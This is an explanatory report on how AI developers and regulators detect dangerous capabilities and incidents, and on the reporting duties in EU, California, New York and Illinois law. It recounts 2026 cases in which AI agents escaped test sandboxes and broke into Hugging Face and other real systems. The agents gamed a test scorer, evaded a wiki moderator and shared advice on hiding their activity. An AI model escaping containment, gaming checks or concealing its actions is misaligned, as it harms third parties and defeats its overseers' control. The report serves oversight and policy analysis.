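# How well AI developers and regulators detect dangerous capabilities and incidents under existing mandates

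## What counts as detecting a dangerous capability or an incident?

Several governments now require the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to look for severe dangers in those models and to report serious failures. The European Union does this through its AI Act and California through a 2025 law called SB 53, and New York will follow in January 2027. These duties depend on detection, because a company cannot report an event that nobody there has noticed. A regulator that relies on companies' reports will usually know no more than the companies do.

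The duties fall mainly on developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Lawmakers usually define them by how much computing power the developer used in training. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can run programs, log in to accounts and send messages, so their errors have effects outside the conversation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting, describes agent incidents as multi-step events with several interacting components. Any single step may look harmless.

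Developers look for dangerous capabilities and incidents mainly through evaluations and monitoring. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the public internet, and switches off the filters that normally block hacking to learn what the model could do without them. Monitoring means checking a model's activity while people train, test or use it. Most monitoring is automatic. Software scans the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and passes suspicious passages to a slower check or to a person. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report, uses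 "monitoring" only for systems already in use. The wider sense is more useful here because some of the most serious events of 2026 took place during testing.

### Capabilities and incidents

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems without human help. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. The legal categories are narrower. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. A model can have a dangerous capability and never be involved in an incident. Incidents can also happen without any unusual ability, such as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files.

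To find a capability, testers set tasks, supply tools and try to get the model's best performance. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt or more time might have changed the result. An incident, by contrast, has already happened at a particular place and time, and finding it means searching records or listening to the people it affected. Neither method can replace the other, because logs won't reveal an ability that nobody has used yet, and a test before release can't detect an agent's later break-in to a server.

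Tests cannot replace the search either. Rao and colleagues note that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, that controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use, and that some models have recognised when they were being evaluated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Tests also cover only the problems that testers think to test for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 disclosed agent events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security test cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so a perfect score would not show whether an agent avoids safety failures like the 92 in the catalogue that involved no attacker.

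OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges three limits of observation: rare failures may take a long time to find, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI therefore adds adversarial auditing, in which AI agents repeatedly alter a situation to try to provoke bad behaviour.

Testing for a dangerous capability sometimes causes an incident. In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym test got out of OpenAI's sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had clearly demonstrated a dangerous capability, but OpenAI did not recognise the incident until about a week after the break-in ended.

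### Detection as a chain

Between an incident and any official response lie five steps:

1. Recording: the event leaves a record, and the record survives.
2. Flagging: a monitor or a person marks it as suspicious.
3. Understanding: a reviewer grasps what happened.
4. Reporting: the organisation judges the event reportable and sends a report.
5. Action: the authority receives the report and does something about it.

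In the OpenAI case, detection failed even though recording and flagging had both worked. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the agents' escape in July, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and they took it offline. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

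A small calculation shows how losses along the chain add up. Suppose that 100 incidents occur in a year and that the law requires a report of every one. All the rates here are invented. Ninety percent of the incidents leave a usable record, someone or something flags 60% of those, reviewers correctly understand 70% of what they see, and the company reports half of what its reviewers have understood. Then

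100 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 18.9

and about 19 incidents reach the authority.

| Step | Success rate (invented) | Incidents left | Total reaching the authority if this step alone never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.9 | 90 | 21.0 |
| Flagging | 0.6 | 54 | 31.5 |
| Understanding | 0.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Reporting | 0.5 | 18.9 | 37.8 |

Reporting is the weakest step, so making it perfect helps most and doubles the total. The steps rank in the same order for small improvements. An increase of ten percentage points adds 3.8 incidents at reporting, 3.2 at flagging, 2.7 at understanding and 2.1 at recording.

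But a law that improves only reporting can't raise the total above 38. Of the other 62 incidents, 10 weren't recorded, 36 were recorded but not flagged, and 16 were flagged but misread by a reviewer. A fine for failing to report would help with these only if it led the company to keep better logs or watch more closely, and it could also give the company a reason not to look. However carefully an authority studies the reports it receives, it still has only the 19. Getting more than half of the incidents reported would also require improving an earlier step. For example, raising the flagging rate to 0.9, together with perfect reporting, would bring the total to 57.

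Multiplying the rates is valid as long as each rate refers to the cases that survived the previous step, but the result hides differences between incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters between a harm and its entry in a public database, and argues that the filters' biases multiply. Sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers passes easily, while slow, diffuse harm in a poorly documented setting mostly drops out. Suppose two kinds of incident are equally common, but one has a 95% chance of passing each of four steps and the other has a 50% chance. About 81% of the first kind and 6% of the second get through, so the authority sees about 13 of the first for every one of the second. Improving one step will probably also help less than the simple multiplication suggests, because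 the extra cases it lets through are likely to be obscure ones, which other steps also tend to miss.

### Who can see what

Evidence of an incident is often spread across several organisations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor sees every possible sign of harm.

The developer has the most information. It can usually read the model's inputs and outputs and the logs of its own computers, but it can't follow events once they leave its systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the "observability gap". The company that supplies a model sees the requests to the model and the account behind them, while an outsider who deals with the agent sees its actions. Neither can connect the agent to the account from its own observations.

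Even the contractor that builds an evaluation may not know how the test machines connect to the outside world. In tests by Anthropic's contractor Irregular, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations because machines that should have been offline had live internet access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the faulty set-up until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

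Cloud providers can see traffic and computing loads, but generally not what task an agent is pursuing. Customers see the results, such as a missing file or a false claim that a job is done, but rarely the cause, and they can't easily learn whether other customers had the same trouble. Much of what customers know never reaches the developer. Rao and colleagues cite research on legal obstacles to sharing activity logs, which may contain personal data or be covered by privacy promises to business customers.

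Victims do not always detect an intrusion or know who caused it. Two of the three organisations in the Anthropic case had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, the security news site CyberScoop reported. Hugging Face did detect a break-in, which it announced on 16 July, but it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. The two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they found that they were probably investigating the same event.

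Regulators have the least direct view and rely mainly on what others send them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined asks a single actor to report on what it controls, and none requires anyone to combine reports across providers. If a pattern were spread thinly across five developers, each developer and the regulator might see only a fragment of it.

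### Recall, precision, coverage and delay

Recall and precision measure how well a detection method works. Recall is the share of real cases it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that declare a task complete when it is not. A simple statistical detector that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. In 1,000 runs, that means 100 flags, 50 of them correct, and about 19 false successes left unreviewed. Flagging only 5% of runs halved the reviewers' work but cut the share of false successes caught to 51%.

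Precision also depends on how common the problem is, so laboratory figures are easy to misread. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a new detector of misaligned agent actions reached a precision of up to 89.9%, compared with around 50% for some older methods. However, the test set was balanced between good and bad actions, while in real use most actions are fine. A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would have a precision of 89% on a balanced set. If one action in a thousand were bad, the same detector would raise 80 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones per 100,000 actions, a precision below 1%.

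Coverage is the share of relevant models, activities and places that a method examines. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, drawing on OpenAI's own account, reported that the company had no misbehaviour monitors running on the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the July incident began. Recall there was therefore zero, however good the monitors were. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November monitoring was in place across "most internal and external deployment settings". In the invented example above, a monitor with a recall of 0.8 that covers three quarters of the activity could produce the flagging rate of 0.6.

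Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that a scan of roughly 141,000 test records missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in there. The company then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that passed an initial filter and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

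Detection delay is the time between the start of an event and its recognition by someone able to act. That fourth break-in dated from January, so the delay was about seven months. In September, according to OpenAI's account in Diario TI, its monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model was reaching the internet from a supposedly closed environment, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. An alert that nobody understands does not end the delay, so the alarm of 27 June does not count as detection of what the agents were doing.

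### Why a count of reports is not enough

Recall is the share of real cases that are detected, so measuring it requires knowing how many real cases there are. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows that number, because undetected cases don't appear on any list. Researchers can estimate the number of undetected cases, with difficulty, but a count of reports doesn't include that estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. Their example is conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts and a chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found one individual case in a public database for 2024 and three for 2025. From usage data, they estimated 2.4 million such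 conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The gap is enormous, though the figures measure somewhat different things, since news reports mostly cover conversations that ended in physical harm and the estimates extrapolate OpenAI's data to all chatbots. Conversations in which people sought this kind of help grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third even though their number rose.

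Incident counts also depend on who is able to look. A May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, using non-public information from four large developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* acknowledges that the company started its own search only after OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July. In June 2026, the count of known break-ins by Claude during these tests would have been zero, although the earliest of the four break-ins had happened five months before.

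## What do current laws require developers and regulators to find and report?

Laws on frontier models contain three duties that are easy to confuse:

- a duty to look, which obliges a developer to test its models or search for incidents
- a duty to report, which obliges it to tell an authority about certain events once it knows of them
- a duty to follow its own safety framework, which obliges it to do what it has promised in a published document

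A developer can meet one of these duties and fail another. One that never reads its logs can still comply with a duty to report, because it knows of nothing to report. But if its framework promises a weekly log review, skipping a week violates the duty to follow that framework, even if nothing went wrong that week.

The EU AI Act directly requires developers to look for severe risks. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly do this indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe in a framework how they will look for such risks and then to follow it. All four laws also require reporting, with different triggers and deadlines.

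### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the official text, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The usual test is whether training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide. The three state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

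Since August 2025, Article 55 has given the providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.
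4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The duty to look therefore covers both capabilities and incidents. The Act also requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, but it does not list particular tests.

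It is harder to tell whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act regulates models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point. But a provider can place a model on the market without selling it separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own product or service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

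The duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident. As Sidhu and colleagues set it out, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
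- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have actually happened, so a near miss doesn't qualify. The word "indirectly" widens the definition to include harms where the AI system wasn't the immediate cause.

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the Code's deadlines for a first report as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and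 15 days for the remaining serious harms. For infrastructure disruptions and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report.

The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Such a theft might cause none of the Act's four harms. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding. It is still disputed whether the 2026 break-ins met the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

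A provider's first report under the Code can be incomplete, with the provider recording what is missing. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports cover the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it, the corrective measures, and the root cause.

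The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users, outside developers and other third parties a clear way to report them. To assess capabilities, providers run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a full assessment of systemic risk before putting it on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They repeat the full assessment before updating the Model Report, which sets out a particular model's risks and safeguards.

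The Code covers near misses in two ways. Act legal notes that a report on a serious incident should include connected patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as near-miss data. Without a serious incident, a near miss matters mainly if it gives the provider reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes that the AI Office would therefore learn of a near miss most quickly through an update to the provider's safety framework or Model Report, and that the provider judges whether the update is necessary.

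The AI Office can act without waiting for reports. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Providers have to notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model in this class, so the Office should learn of such models before their release.

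#### High-risk systems under Article 73

A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty, under Article 73, from model providers' duty under Article 55. Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 sets its own deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. It has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches.

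This regime does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records a grace period for incident reporting. The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision will report directly to that Office, as the law firm Abreu Advogados notes, while other providers will report to national authorities.

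### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

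The central concept is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

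A developer has to report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

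Deception of the developer is the only category of incident that can qualify without any harm. A theft of weights that injures nobody falls outside the definition, however valuable the model. In Europe, the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report such a theft. The deception category excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so if testers build a scenario to see whether a model will disable its monitor, and it does, the developer has nothing to report. This exclusion doesn't seem to cover everything that happens in a test. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the deception might still qualify, provided that it also demonstrated the increase in catastrophic risk.

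A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too. The Office must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's models or logs. From January 2027, the Office must send the state legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

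SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including assessing whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, using outside evaluators, and identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The duty to evaluate models comes only through this framework, so the developer decides most of what it must do, and the law sets no minimum number or quality of tests. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they still have to report incidents.

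When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The internal-use summaries matter for detection because developers often use a model internally before releasing it, when no outside customer could notice a problem.

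AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that the law also protects employees who report dangers. The main protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, unless the complaint is about them. In court, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way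 anyway.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them, so they face no fine if they don't.

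### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They adopt California's computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident. Both shorten California's 15-day deadline for ordinary reports to 72 hours and keep its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

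Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten matters; California's law does not include the words "in detail". Developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such express limit.

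Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Incident reporting starts in 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

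The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor would still examine how the developer identifies incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but the law doesn't require a check that every reportable incident was reported to the state. Developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Fines match New York's, and the whistleblower rules largely follow California's.

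| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | EU: Article 73 | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models with systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | High-risk AI systems | Frontier models, above 10^26 operations | As California | As California |
| Duty to look | In the Act itself; details in the Code | Monitoring after sale, under a neighbouring article | Through the developer's framework | Through the developer's framework | Through the framework, with a yearly audit, from 2028 |
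| Duty to report | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
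| Clock starts at | Awareness of the model's involvement (Code) | Awareness; sooner action once a causal link is likely | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Duty to follow own framework | For signatories of the Code | None | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | Administrative fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
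| Reporting applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### What starts the clock

When each of these deadlines starts depends on what the developer knows, not on when the incident occurs. The laws describe that knowledge in different words.

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a developer loses control of a model on 1 March and someone dies as a result, but there is no further danger. An automatic alert on 5 March goes unread. On 10 March an engineer reads the logs and sees that the model was probably involved. On 20 March an internal investigation confirms it.

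In Illinois, the engineer's reading of the logs would probably support a reasonable belief, so the report is due on 13 March. New York's deadline has two triggers, a determination that an incident has occurred and knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief, so the natural reading gives 13 March there too. If a developer could wait for its own determination, it would have until 23 March, but the reasonable-belief trigger would then have little effect. A signatory of the Code has ten days from becoming aware of the model's involvement, so its report is due on 20 March. In California, the deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. The report is due on 25 March if discovery happened on 10 March, or on 4 April if it happened only when the investigation ended.

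Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of two, ten and 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and they apply even if it is still investigating the cause.

None of the texts settles whether the unread alert of 5 March counts as awareness or discovery. If the engineer had never opened the logs, no reporting deadline would have started under any of these texts. The developer might still have broken a duty to look, under Article 55 in Europe or under its own framework in the American states.

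### Other countries and the US federal government

Few other governments have comparable rules. The *Mapping* study, published in August 2026, examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one and excluding the United States and China. It recorded 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 confirmed absences, where the researchers looked for a rule and established that there was none. One jurisdiction can account for several of either, and the 27 provisions include recommendations as well as binding duties.

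Eight of the jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no provision that imposes such a duty. France and Germany have none of their own and rely on EU law. Nine of the 27 provisions apply to the company that provides the AI, but only three of those nine are binding and in force, and the *Mapping* study traces all three to the EU. Elsewhere, the duty usually falls on someone other than the provider. Under South Korea's voluntary guidance, financial companies should report immediately when an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur, which covers some near misses. Several of India's provisions work through existing rules on cyber incidents and online platforms, and two of these provisions have a six-hour deadline.

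The study also checked whether each duty had what it would need to work: someone to report to, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence, two from the EU and one for AI incidents in Brazil's courts. The study also found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models. Of the 127 prohibitions it examined on particular uses, capabilities or outcomes of AI, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach.

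The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Some older laws apply when an incident has particular consequences, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. A publicly traded company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach or effect on investors or consumers. Under the three state laws, if a federal rule with equivalent or stricter incident reporting is introduced, the state can let developers comply with that rule instead. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits, and developers would still have to send New York copies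 of the reports.

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord sets out how they promise to check their own work, but it does not legally require them to report what they find.

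## Who discovered the AI incidents of 2026, and how long did it take?

The longest part of the delay in 2026 was often the time before a developer knew about an incident, when no reporting deadline applied.

Five cases give some idea of how the incidents were discovered. In three of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, turned a German website called DseWiki into a message board, and got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the fourth, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests, and in the fifth, Google's Gemini model also reached real systems during a test. The first four cases have at least a rough chronology, but the Gemini case has almost none.

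### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the events leading up to it began on 20 April, when, according to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the company's internal software store. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and began adding their own. The next day an agent searched Hugging Face with a user's access token, a kind of password, already exposed on the public internet. On 26 May some agents reached the internet through the store. Others, which had controlled web access, used exposed tokens to write files to Hugging Face.

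Around the same date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest known time anyone noticed the behaviour, about 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was part of the July incident. But the research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the board and the internet route were open. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, and two days later agents running that model had found a new way to leave each other notes.

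The new board grew quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that by 13 July, 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

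Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". That probably means between Monday and Wednesday, two to four days after the agents first extracted internal data on 11 July. The company uses an AI model to separate security signals from noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

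OpenAI discovered the same incident separately. On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

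Accounts differ on who noticed first. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI did not know of the hack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. This doesn't fit OpenAI's chronology, in which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and only nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the match on 20 July. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He wrote that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, which agrees with the technical report. However, he dates the companies' first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

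Reuters reported that OpenAI took several days to connect its agent to the attack. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI's own later chronology supports the reported delay of several days.

Hugging Face most likely noticed the break-in four to six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour in May but did not see where it might lead. Identifying the attacker required evidence from both companies.

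### DseWiki

DseWiki is a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to tbreak (2026), a technology site, agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. Willison reconstructs what followed. A human moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June the agents had worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

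Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised what the pages were until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd then found them while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September, the same day as Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had used the wiki to share test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding what they did.

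Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits in the episode, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 distinct names. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names only roughly indicates the number of agents.

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to infer whose agents these were. The edits came faster than a person could make them and dealt with the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited repeatedly. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's.

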